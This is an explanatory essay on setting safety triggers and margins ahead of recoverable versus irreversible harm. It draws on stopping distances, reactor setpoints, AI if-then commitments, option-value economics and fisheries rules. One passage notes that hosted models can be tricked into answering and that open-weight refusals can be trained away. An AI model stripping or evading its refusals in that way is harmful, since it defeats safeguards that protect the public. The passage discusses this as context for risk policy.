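# Triggers that guard against irreversible harm and triggers that guard against recoverable harm

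## Triggers, margins and the kinds of irreversibility

Many safety rules require someone to act when a measured quantity reaches a set value. Fisheries managers cut the permitted catch when a stock shrinks to a certain size, bank supervisors step in when a bank's capital falls below a certain ratio, and a nuclear reactor's protection system shuts it down when pressure or temperature climbs too high. Rule-makers set that value some way short of the point where the damage starts. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have written similar rules for their own models, based on measures of dangerous abilities. Acting early has drawbacks, because boats stay in port, banks lend less and companies hold back useful products. Rule-makers therefore have to decide how early to require action, and whether that should change when the damage can't be repaired.

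### The parts of a rule

The indicator is the quantity that people measure. The limit is the value that the indicator must not cross, because harm begins there. The trigger is the value at which the rule requires action, and the margin is the distance between the trigger and the limit. The response lag is the time from when the indicator reaches the trigger to when the required action takes effect. The trigger is below the limit if harm occurs when the indicator rises too far, as with reactor pressure, and above the limit if harm occurs when it falls too far, as with the size of a fish stock.

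A driver comes up behind a stationary lorry at 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second. The indicator is the gap to the lorry and the limit is a gap of zero. The driver has to brake before the gap reaches zero, because the car keeps moving while the driver reacts and the brakes work. At this speed the Highway Code, the British government's guide for road users, allows 12 metres for reacting and 24 for braking, or 36 in all, according to the table in the RAC's *Stopping distances*.

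Those 12 metres are based on a reaction time of 0.67 seconds. The Transport Research Laboratory reviewed the academic literature for a road-safety charity and found an average of 1.5 seconds, according to Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*. With the longer reaction time, the car covers about 27 metres before it starts to brake, and the stopping distance rises from 36 metres to the 51 metres reported in The Independent's *Highway Code stopping distances 'woefully short' as drivers' thinking time underestimated*. A driver who trusts the official 36 metres but needs 1.5 seconds to react has about 9 metres left for braking and, if the brakes slow the car evenly, hits the lorry at roughly 31 miles per hour. An error of less than a second in the reaction time has used up most of the braking distance. Such errors can also persist. The official typical distances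 have not changed since the 1960s, according to The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026).

There is a second reason for a margin, which is that drivers misjudge gaps. If this driver's estimate can be wrong by 5 metres, the trigger has to move out by another 5, from 51 metres to 56. Put together, the two reasons give a basic sum:

margin = rate of change × response lag + allowance for measurement error

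The product is simple to calculate when the indicator moves at a steady rate. When the action takes effect gradually, as braking does, the calculation has to use the average rate over the time the action takes. In practice, people often check the indicator only now and then, and the wait until the next check counts as part of the response lag. Often, too, nobody knows exactly where the limit lies, so the allowance has to cover that uncertainty as well as instrument error.

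American reactor rules account for both parts of the margin, lag and measurement error. To allow for lag, federal regulations require operators to set automatic protective devices so that they correct an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. For measurement error, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard under which engineers estimate each random error "95/95", meaning they must be 95 per cent confident that their estimate covers at least 95 per cent of the errors the instrument will make.

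Even with a standard that precise, the allowance depends on judgement. The guide uses the example of a pressure or temperature transmitter whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25 per cent of its measuring range every six months, although the plant will recalibrate it only every 24 months. If the instrument always drifts in the same direction, four periods add up to 1 per cent. If each period's drift is independent of the last, engineers can take the square root of the sum of the four squares, which gives 0.5 per cent. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry have discussed which method is right, and the choice doubles or halves that part of the margin. The commission records that too small an allowance has caused operational problems in the past, and may have let plants run outside their permitted values.

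### Four things that people call irreversible

The discussion so far has not covered whether the harm beyond the limit can be repaired, and the word "irreversible" is too broad to settle this by itself. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours can't be recovered. A rule that treated Jones's lost afternoon like an extinction would be useless, so the word needs a narrower meaning. People use it for at least four different things.

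Harm is irreversible in the strict sense when no available means can restore the earlier state. The extinction of a species is irreversible in this sense, and building on a stretch of wilderness may be too.

Other states do return, but too slowly to matter. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is why Sunstein describes climate change as threatening to be irreversible "at least for all practical purposes". Harm is effectively irreversible when people could undo it in principle, but not within the time that matters to those affected. That time differs from case to case. A fish stock that recovers in fifteen years has recovered quickly by ecological standards, but far too late to help a skipper repay a boat loan.

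People could repair some damage quickly, such as poisoned soil under a town, but only at enormous expense. The size of this obstacle depends on who is paying and what the technology costs that year. Harm counts as recoverable only if the earlier state returns at a bearable cost and within a stated time, so damage that is too expensive to repair does not qualify. If nobody will pay for the repair within the time that matters, the damage is effectively irreversible too.

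The last case is an event that nobody can undo, although the system around it recovers. Suppose a worker dies in a factory, and the factory reopens a month later. Output, employment and profit return to their earlier levels, so an indicator built on any of them would show a full recovery even though the death is permanent. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for something close to this when he includes losses for which something can be done, but not enough. Compensating the worker's family, for example, would not make up for the death. Whether such a harm looks recoverable depends on whether one looks at the system or at the people in it, and rules that monitor a whole system easily miss the difference.

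These distinctions depend partly on facts and partly on values. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. "No available means will restore it" is descriptive, but "bearable cost" and "the time that matters" are evaluative, so two people who agree on every fact about a damaged harbour may still disagree on whether the damage is reversible.

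Permanence is also separate from severity. Losing a family photograph is a small but permanent harm, while a power cut across half a continent may cause vast harm that ends within days. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes a separate principle for each kind of harm. He recommends paying to keep options open when harm is irreversible, and taking special precautions against the worst case when it is catastrophic. Official language tends to combine the two. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on environment and development, calls for precaution against threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so either condition is enough. When an existing rule sets a wide margin in front of a harm that is both huge and permanent, the margin is weak evidence that permanence was the reason for its width, since the size of the harm could explain it just as well.

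### If-then commitments in AI

The AI version of a trigger is called an if-then commitment. Companies began publishing such policies in late 2023, starting with Anthropic in September and OpenAI in December. The name comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by AI researchers and social scientists that urged the major companies to state which safety measures they would take if specific dangerous capabilities appeared in their systems. Most later discussion starts from the general proposal in a 2024 primer by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky had worked on the idea the year before with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

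In Karnofsky's formulation, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not ready. His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He imagines somebody with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Safeguards Y require the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and to store it so securely that a terrorist group is highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

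Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. Users of a hosted model reach it only through the developer's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw their access. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut off those copies afterward. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Users of a hosted model have to trick it into answering, while people who have the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further.

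Karnofsky calls capability X a "tripwire", but in the terms used above it is closer to the limit than to the trigger, since a model with the capability is already dangerous without the safeguards. He recommends a "buffer", under which the safeguards become due when tests suggest that the capability is near. That earlier test result is the trigger. Company policies and laws more often use the term "capability threshold" for a level of dangerous ability at which they require added safeguards. The threshold is a limit if the rule requires action before a model reaches it, and a trigger if the rule requires action only once a model has reached it.

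Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability with two other indicators that a rule could use, training computation and risk. Training computation is easy to measure and even to forecast, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. The European Union's AI Act uses it, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. Risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, is what everyone cares about, and American aviation limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, though, estimates of risk are still highly unreliable. Capability falls between the two in how easily it can be measured and how closely it tracks danger. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

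In an early policy, Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. A model could therefore reach the trigger just after one test and grow by a factor of four before the next. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six, according to the policy text quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer. Dividing six by four leaves a surplus factor of 1.5, and the stated reason for it was to let training continue safely while the tests ran. The buffer therefore covered both the gap between tests and the response lag, but the calculation has no separate figure for measurement error.

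That gap is notable because the measurement is poor. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in the laboratory may succeed in a slightly different setting or after somebody has improved it. They conclude that decisions which depend on staying short of a red line need large safety margins, and that better tests would allow smaller ones. Tests can also overstate a capability, when a model passes because it has memorised similar problems.

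The tests in use when the first policies came out were also much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood for. A model might have to answer questions about biology, for example, rather than guide an amateur through making a weapon. A model that fails such a test is probably far from having the dangerous capability, but if it passes, nobody knows how much margin remains. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that are practical to run. In one such test, the model might guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be safe, but no practical test could establish that, and he thinks developers should then act as if the model had the dangerous capability.

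Karnofsky's criteria for choosing tripwires include the size of the damage, which must be either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. These thresholds measure severity. No criterion specifically covers permanence, but it comes up when the Carnegie Endowment primer discusses open-weight models. Karnofsky sees a case for a commitment never to publish the weights of a model that has the weapons capability, and leaves open whether the benefits of open models outweigh it. He also accepts that some risks might justify tighter safeguards on a company's own servers without justifying a ban on publication. The trigger for banning publication would then be set at a higher level of risk than the trigger for tightening safeguards on hosted models, because of what the public would lose from a ban.

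Should a trigger sit further from the limit when the harm cannot be undone, and if so, by how much? Suppose a developer has one model and one set of test results, and is choosing between hosting the model and publishing its weights, which it could not take back. The indicator moves at the same speed in both cases and the tests are equally unreliable. If the response lag up to the decision is also the same, the basic sum gives the same margin, because it has no term for what happens after the indicator crosses the limit. The most obvious place to add one is the allowance for error. Engineers who accept 95 per cent confidence against a harm they can repair might ask for 99.9 per cent against one they cannot.

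## How irreversibility changes the best margin, and when it does not

When a rule-maker requires 99.9 per cent confidence instead of 95, the margin widens, so people act sooner and more often act unnecessarily. Whether the extra confidence is worth this depends on how bad it is to act when the indicator would have stayed on the safe side of the limit anyway, compared with holding back and letting it cross.

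### Weighing the two mistakes

Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and D the extra cost of crossing the limit compared with having acted in time. If the indicator will cross with probability p unless somebody acts, then acting wastes C with probability 1 − p, and holding back costs D with probability p. The two expected costs are equal when

p = C / (C + D)

If a crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the tolerable chance of crossing is 1 in 20, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. So an engineer who uses 95 per cent out of habit is acting as if this ratio were correct, whether or not anyone has checked it.

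Permanence affects the best margin through D. Economists usually discount later losses, counting them for less than the same losses today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a steady loss of 1 a year is worth 4.6 today if it lasts five years and 33.3 if it lasts for ever, so permanence multiplies the damage by about 7.2. The multiplier falls to 3.4 at a discount rate of 7 per cent and rises to 20.5 at 1 per cent. It also rises if the lost thing would have become more valuable over time, as a forest might when other forests disappear. If the yearly loss grows by 1 per cent a year, the multiplier at a 3 per cent discount rate is 10.5.

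The comparison also depends on how long the recoverable harm lasts. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss that lasts fifty years has 78 per cent of the present value of a permanent one. Eventual recovery from such a long-lasting harm makes little difference to the calculation, which is a good reason to treat effectively irreversible harm much like strictly irreversible harm.

To turn a tolerable chance into a margin, the rule-maker needs to know how large the measurement errors are. As an invented example, suppose that harm occurs when the indicator rises too far. Suppose also that the error in the natural logarithm of the reading is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, so readings are typically wrong by about a fifth. The limit then has to be e^(0.2z) times the trigger, where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves just the tolerable chance in the tail of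 the distribution. Some fisheries managers set catch limits with a formula of the same form.

With C = 1 and D = 19, z is 1.64 and the limit is 1.39 times the trigger, a buffer of 39 per cent. If D = 19 represents a harm that lasts five years, making that harm permanent raises D to about 136. The tolerable chance of crossing the limit then falls from 5 per cent to 0.73 per cent, z rises to 2.44 and the buffer widens to 63 per cent. The buffer less than doubles, although crossing the limit is about seven times as bad, because on a bell curve a modest extra distance removes most of the remaining risk.

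An instrument can fail outright, or a model of a fish stock can leave out something important, and then the estimate is wrong by far more than usual. Statisticians often represent such errors with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. With three degrees of freedom, its tails are very heavy.

| Error in the logarithm of the reading | Buffer, five-year harm (D = 19) | Buffer, permanent harm (D = 136) |
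|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.2 | 39% | 63% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.2 | 60% | 177% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 0.2 | 31% | 80% |

With normal errors, permanence adds 24 percentage points to the buffer. If the harm is permanent and the errors are heavy-tailed with the same scale, the buffer grows by another 114 points. The shape of the error can therefore matter much more than permanence. Part of the 114-point increase occurs because a t distribution has a larger standard deviation than a normal distribution with the same scale. The last row of the table removes this effect by making the standard deviations equal. Heavy-tailed errors then need a narrower buffer than normal errors when the harm is recoverable, and a wider one when it is permanent.

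When harm is permanent, the right buffer therefore depends on large, rare errors, which are the hardest to observe. An error large enough to use up the permanent-harm buffer should occur about once in 137 readings, so a developer with a few dozen past tests of its models cannot tell from them whether the right buffer is 63 per cent or 177 per cent.

### Waiting in order to learn

These calculations assume that the rule-maker will learn nothing new later. People often learn more by waiting, but they cannot use what they learn to undo an irreversible step. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits the value of being able to act on later knowledge, and so favours irreversible development too much. This is called quasi-option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

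Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the argument in two periods. In period 1 the decision-maker either holds back or goes ahead, and going ahead is final. The uncertainty about costs and benefits clears up between the periods. Write V(1) for the expected value of going ahead at once. The value of holding back depends on how far the decision-maker looks ahead:

- Vn(0) is the value of holding back if the choice is now or never.
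- Vp(0) is the value if the decision-maker may still go ahead in period 2, but expects to learn nothing before then.
- Vl(0) is the value if the decision-maker expects to choose in period 2 with the uncertainty resolved.

Three differences follow. The net present value, NPV, is V(1) − Vn(0), which is what a conventional analysis calculates. The simple option value, SOV, is Vp(0) − Vn(0), the value of being able to go ahead later. The quasi-option value, QOV, is Vl(0) − Vp(0), the value of what one learns by waiting. Going ahead at once is best only if V(1) exceeds Vl(0). Subtracting Vn(0) from both sides gives Traeger's rule, which is to act now only if

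NPV > QOV + SOV

Suppose a company can release a product that earns 5 in each of two periods but has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm worth 60 in the second period. The company cannot recall the product once it is released. The NPV of releasing now is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4, so under a conventional analysis the company should release. If it waits and learns nothing, releasing in period 2 would be worth 5 − 6 = −1, so it would never release and the SOV is zero. If it waits and learns whether the product is harmful, it releases only in the 90 per cent of cases where the product is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The QOV is therefore 4.5, which is more than the NPV, so the company should wait.

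Now suppose the company could withdraw the product before the harm occurred. Releasing at once would earn 5 in period 1 and an average of 4.5 in period 2, for a total of 9.5. Waiting would give up the first 5 and gain nothing. The product, the test results and the chance of harm are the same in both versions, so the ability to withdraw alone reverses the decision.

The tolerable-chance formula gives the same answer. Delaying a safe product costs 5, and releasing a harmful one costs 50 (the harm of 60 less the company's earnings of 10). The tolerable chance of harm is therefore 5/(5 + 50), or about 9 per cent, just below the actual chance of 10 per cent. The conventional analysis would have allowed release at any chance of harm up to 16.7 per cent. The formula already compares release with waiting to learn, so a rule-maker who added an allowance for quasi-option value would count the same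 loss twice.

The simple option value (SOV) was zero in the previous example, but it can change the decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 at the start and returns either 4 or nothing with equal probability, so its net present value (NPV) is 1. Let β, which is below 1, be the weight the decision-maker gives to next period's welfare. The quasi-option value (QOV) is β/2, which is always less than 1, so someone who compared only the QOV with the NPV would always go ahead. But the project would still be worth doing next period even without new information, so the SOV is β. The QOV and SOV add up to 3β/2, which exceeds the NPV when β is above two-thirds, and waiting is then the better choice.

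Waiting gains nothing if nobody can learn more in the meantime, a point stressed in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis. In the product example, suppose that tests during the waiting period detect only half of harmful products. The company will then sometimes release a harmful product even after waiting, so waiting is worth only 1.75, compared with 4 for releasing at once. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the tests catch about 91 per cent of harmful products. That standard is hard to meet for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues observed, tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability. Waiting also achieves less if rivals will soon release the same capability.

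With most triggers, the irreversible step is a failure to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, apply the argument to a polluted lake. As nutrients from sewage build up, algae spread and trout decline. If the authorities stop the pollution early enough, the trout eventually return, perhaps after many years. If they stop it later, another fish may have replaced the trout, and cleaner water will not bring them back. Authorities who control the pollution and then learn that the lake was in no danger can let the discharges resume, but if they wait, they may learn of the danger too late. Acting early therefore keeps the options open, which is the most direct case for a wider margin before irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann treat harm as irreversible if recovery takes longer than the planning horizon, so their argument also covers effectively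 irreversible harm.

Little evidence exists on how large quasi-option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the adjustment mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries. By contrast, respondents to a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, put the cost of committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. But that survey had only 158 respondents, and it concerned a cleaner lake, where a wrong decision would do only modest harm.

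Sunstein's irreversible harm principle, that it is worth paying to keep options open, rests on the same reasoning. But keeping an option open can cost more than the option is worth. With a 5 per cent chance of harm in the product example, releasing at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 4.75, so the company should release the product even though it can never take it back.

### The same risk, many times over

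Rules apply to more than one decision. If each decision carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss, the chance of at least one loss over fifty decisions is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Keeping the total risk at 1 per cent would require a risk of only about 0.02 per cent per decision. With the normal errors used earlier, that would widen the buffer from 59 per cent to 103 per cent. With heavy-tailed errors of the same scale, the limit would have to be more than thirty times the trigger, which few rule-makers could accept.

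Recoverable harms also happen more often when people take the risk more often. But the system has time to recover between accidents, and the people in charge can widen the margin after the first one. When the loss is permanent, later decisions start from a damaged state, and if the thing lost was unique, the corrected rule has nothing left to protect.

The 39 per cent figure assumes that the risks of the fifty decisions are independent. If all fifty rely on the same test, and the only danger is a single hidden flaw in that test, then either all are safe or none is, and the total risk stays at 1 per cent. Most real cases fall between these two extremes, because successive decisions share some sources of error but not others.

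Repetition does not by itself call for a wider margin if the rule-maker has valued D properly, because the rule-maker has then already accounted, in each decision, for the small chance of losing everything that would have followed. Repetition becomes a problem when someone accepts a 1 per cent chance because it sounds small, or when fifty separate companies each accept 1 per cent and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

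### Precautions that nobody can undo

So far a false alarm has caused only a temporary loss, such as a fishing fleet missing a season. But the loss can also be permanent. A government that orders a coal-fired power station to close cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be small, and a fishing town that loses its processing plant may never get another. Suppose that in the earlier illustration the loss from acting needlessly also lasted five years, and that it too becomes permanent. C and D then both rise by a factor of 7.2, so the two changes cancel out, and the tolerable chance returns to 5 per cent and the buffer to 39 per cent.

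The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where both warming and spending to control it may be impossible to undo, and Sunstein raises the same difficulty for his own principle. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, work out how this difficulty affects a trigger. In their model, a pollutant builds up, decays slowly and fluctuates at random, and damage rises more than in proportion to the amount present. A planner can make one investment that permanently lowers emissions, but cannot recover the money. They find that the planner should invest when the stock of pollutant reaches a critical level.

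Saphores and Carr credit the economist Charles Kolstad with the point that two kinds of permanence affect this trigger. The planner has a reason to invest early because the pollution is long-lasting, but also a reason to wait and see whether the investment is needed, because it can't be undone. When the random fluctuations are small, a little more uncertainty tends to bring action forward where cutting emissions is cheap relative to the damage, and can delay it where cutting is expensive. Once the fluctuations are large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately, whatever the current stock. Damage rises faster than the stock does, so larger fluctuations raise the expected damage without changing the price of the investment.

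That last result depends on what the planner is uncertain about. Saphores and Carr contrast it with earlier work by Robert Pindyck, in which the planner was uncertain about the money value of the damage and greater uncertainty led to delay. They also assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever the planner does. Their model therefore doesn't support a general rule of widening the margin whenever harm is permanent. The rule-maker first has to ask how easily people could reverse the required action. Postponing a product by three months is easy to reverse for the company, but not for a patient who needed it during those months.

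### Learning only from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes a formal case for going slowly with AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning the new technology turns out to have uses whose damage exceeds its benefits. If it does, each sector that has adopted the new technology may be unable to switch back. Society does not know whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it less likely that one will come.

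In this model, a sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the current expected rate of disasters, multiplied by the probability that the sector cannot switch back and by the value at stake if it cannot. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero and sectors would adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old, so irreversibility accounts for all of the delay in adoption.

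The delay can be long. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever come, an average wait of twenty years if it does, a one-in-two chance that an adopting sector is stuck with the technology, and damage of between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about forty years when the new technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost sixty when it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage it can do grows along with its benefits, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make this last result conditional on the damage being large.

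The model assumes that learning depends only on the passage of time. Under its updating rule, the 20 per cent chance of a disaster falls to about 8 per cent after twenty years without one and 3 per cent after forty, even if no sector has adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption may add to the risks or help people learn about them.

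Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption in a two-period model where harm comes to light only through use. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in period 1 equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so a planner who lets a tenth of the economy adopt has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the harm. If no harm is discovered, the planner becomes more confident that AI is harmless, and more so when adoption has been wide.

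Take a benefit of 1 per unit of adoption, damage of 4 per unit if AI is harmful, and a planner who counts period 2 at nine-tenths of period 1. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt if the chance of harm were below 25 per cent. If the planner can reverse adoption and learns from it, Gans's payoffs favour full adoption up to about 39 per cent, because one bad period is a price worth paying to find out. (The bound printed in his draft would give 61 per cent, but it has a minus sign where his payoff formula requires a plus.)

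If adoption is irreversible, the best level of adoption depends on how likely the planner initially thinks harm is. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt everywhere. Under Gans's payoffs, a planner who can learn from use should adopt in about 69 per cent of the economy and hold back the rest until more is known. At 27 per cent, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt nowhere, but one who can learn from use should adopt in about 45 per cent of the economy to gain information. Above roughly 29 per cent, the planner should adopt nowhere. Learning by use therefore makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists bolder. Gans also considers the case where a laboratory can discover the harm without any adoption. Optimists then delay irreversible adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, and pessimists have no reason to adopt early.

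Neither assumption about learning is right for every harm. Laboratory tests can find direct effects, such as the side effects of drugs. Gans points out that they are much worse at finding effects that appear only after people have changed their behaviour. A new social-media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but alter how people behave once everybody uses it. The choice between the two models therefore depends on which harm the trigger guards against. Laboratory tests can measure whether an AI model can guide an amateur through making a weapon, but they can hardly show what ten years of AI tutoring will do to schoolchildren.

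It also matters how much a small trial reveals. Environmental economists studied this problem long before the debate about AI. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) includes the example of drilling for oil, where a deeper hole destroys more of the land but is more likely to settle whether there is oil. It also describes a 1984 model by Freeman in which any amount of development, however small, reveals everything. The best policy in that model is either to develop fully or to develop a tiny piece and look. Gans instead assumes that a 1 per cent trial has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the harm. If small trials reveal more than that, a planner can get most of the information while exposing very little. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* calls for small-scale experiments instead of a pause in the hope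 that this is so.

The chance to learn by developing part of a natural area can even lead to more preservation. In *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, Attanasi and Montesano (2011) model a decision-maker who may receive news about the area just by waiting, and then add the option to learn by developing part of it. They call the gain from this option the testing value. The best choice in their model is to develop everything or nothing when testing isn't possible, but when it is, someone who would have developed everything may develop only a part and keep the rest until the results are in. The area saved this way is larger when outside research is more likely to produce an answer, so trials and research can support each other.

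All these arguments for learning by use assume that a partial step is possible. In the example with a 27 per cent chance of harm, a planner who had to choose between irreversible adoption everywhere and none at all would choose none, because the planner would get the information too late to use it. A company that hosts an AI model can offer it to a thousand users and watch what happens, but it can't run such a trial by publishing the weights, because copies can spread from a single download.

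## Fish stocks and banks: triggers for harm that can be repaired

Fishing rules and bank rules deal with harm that people know how to repair. Their designers expect some stocks to shrink too far and some banks to fail, and the rules include a plan for what happens next.

### The margin for a fish stock

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises governments on how much fish their fleets can take from the North-East Atlantic. It tracks each stock by its spawning biomass, the total weight of the fish old enough to breed. The limit is called Blim, and a stock below it is likely to produce fewer young. The trigger is the precautionary biomass, Bpa, which ICES calculates as

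Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the natural logarithm of the latest biomass estimate. If Blim is 100,000 tonnes and σ is 0.2, Bpa is 139,000 tonnes.

This is the earlier buffer formula with the tolerable chance fixed at 5 per cent. Magnusson explains in *Bpa* that managers can compare the estimate with Bpa to see whether they can be at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above the limit.

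By the tolerable-chance formula, a 5 per cent chance of crossing the limit is right when crossing it is 19 times as bad as a needless cut in fishing. But ICES uses the same multiplier, 1.645, for fast-breeding herring and slow-breeding deep-water fish, so the width of the margin depends only on σ. The margin does not account for recovery time, although the catch rule for Antarctic krill does. Nor does it account for response lag. Scientists estimate the stock in one year and the catch limit applies in the next, so the rule that sets the catch has to deal with the delay.

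That rule usually cuts fishing in steps or along a slope. The Norwegian spring-spawning herring stock collapsed in the late 1960s, and in 1999 the governments that share it agreed on a limit of 2.5 million tonnes and a trigger of 5 million. A trigger at twice the limit corresponds to a σ of about 0.42. Above the trigger, fishing mortality (F, the rate at which fishing removes fish) was to stay below 0.125, or about 12 per cent of the stock a year. Below the trigger, F was to fall at least as steeply as a straight line from 0.125 at the trigger to 0.05 at the limit.

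The catches in this table are rough because they are calculated as if the spawning stock were the whole fished stock and no fish died naturally during the year.

| Estimated spawning stock | Highest F | Approximate catch | Chance that the stock is really below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million tonnes | 0.125 | 705,000 tonnes | 2% |
| 5 million tonnes (trigger) | 0.125 | 588,000 tonnes | 5% |
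| 4 million tonnes | 0.095 | 363,000 tonnes | 13% |
| 3 million tonnes | 0.065 | 189,000 tonnes | 33% |
| 2.5 million tonnes (limit) | 0.050 | 122,000 tonnes | 50% |

When the stock halves from 6 million tonnes to 3 million, the catch falls by 73 per cent, but the boats are still fishing. Reducing the catch gradually makes false alarms less harmful. If scientists slightly underestimate the stock, the fleet loses a little of its catch, whereas it would lose the whole season under a rule that closed the fishery outright. The trigger can therefore be set further from the limit than if it required closure.

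A margin above the limit, however carefully calculated, gives little protection if the limit itself is too low. An ICES workshop that compared the organisation's methods with those of other countries found that ICES estimates of Blim were inconsistent, and that some were below 10 per cent of the unfished stock.

### How often stocks come back

Neubauer and three colleagues (2013) studied 153 fish and invertebrate stocks that had fallen below half of BMSY, the biomass that supports the largest long-term catch. The stocks had fallen that low 184 times in total, and the researchers modelled how many years they took to return to BMSY. Many stocks had not recovered when the data ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, which counts an unfinished recovery as taking at least the time observed so far.

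For a stock at 40 per cent of BMSY, the model's median recovery time was 5 years with no fishing and 8 years if fleets kept fishing at FMSY, the rate that gives the largest long-term catch. Fishing increased the uncertainty much more than the median. The middle half of the predictions ran from 3 to 10 years without fishing, and from 5 to 27 years with it. A manager who allows fishing at FMSY during a recovery can therefore expect it to take about three years longer, with a substantial risk that it will take more than a decade longer.

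Collapsed stocks, those below 20 per cent of BMSY, recovered more slowly and less predictably. The median recovery time for some collapsed cod stocks was still about 10 years, with a wide spread. Atlantic halibut off New England had spent about a century at roughly 1 per cent of BMSY before rebuilding began. However, long periods of moderate overfishing seemed to shorten later recoveries, possibly because the fish had adapted by maturing earlier.

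So how far a stock falls matters a great deal, and a margin that allows a 5 per cent chance of crossing the limit may still make a collapse very unlikely. In the herring example, if the estimate is 5 million tonnes and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the stock is below half its limit is only about 1 in 2,000. Managers can accept a modest margin before the first harm if it also leaves a wide margin before the harm that is hard to repair.

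Managers often lost this advantage by acting late. Of the 62 stocks in Neubauer's data that were still depleted, only 23 per cent were being fished at rates below FMSY. Jeffrey Hutchings, who co-wrote the study, said in Dalhousie University's *Don't call it a comeback* (2013) that politicians often delay cuts in fishing because they fear short-term job losses. The study covers only stocks with formal assessments, which are probably better managed than the rest, so its recovery times may be optimistic for fisheries in general.

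American law requires a rebuilding plan once a fish stock is overfished, meaning too small to keep supporting its largest long-term catch. According to *Status of Stocks 2024*, the annual report of the federal agency NOAA Fisheries, 51 stocks were rebuilt between 2000 and the end of 2024. A stock counts as rebuilt only when it reaches its target size. At the end of 2024, 42 stocks were overfished and 48 were in rebuilding plans, including 10 that were no longer overfished but had yet to reach their targets. The agency knew the overfished status of only 263 of the 522 stocks it manages.

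Fishing pressure has fallen further since then. Cooke (2026), in *Number of stocks on NOAA’s overfishing list drops to an all-time low*, writes that the number of stocks that fleets were catching too fast dropped from 23 to 15 in the next annual report. But a stock can leave the overfishing list long before its numbers recover, because the list measures how hard people fish.

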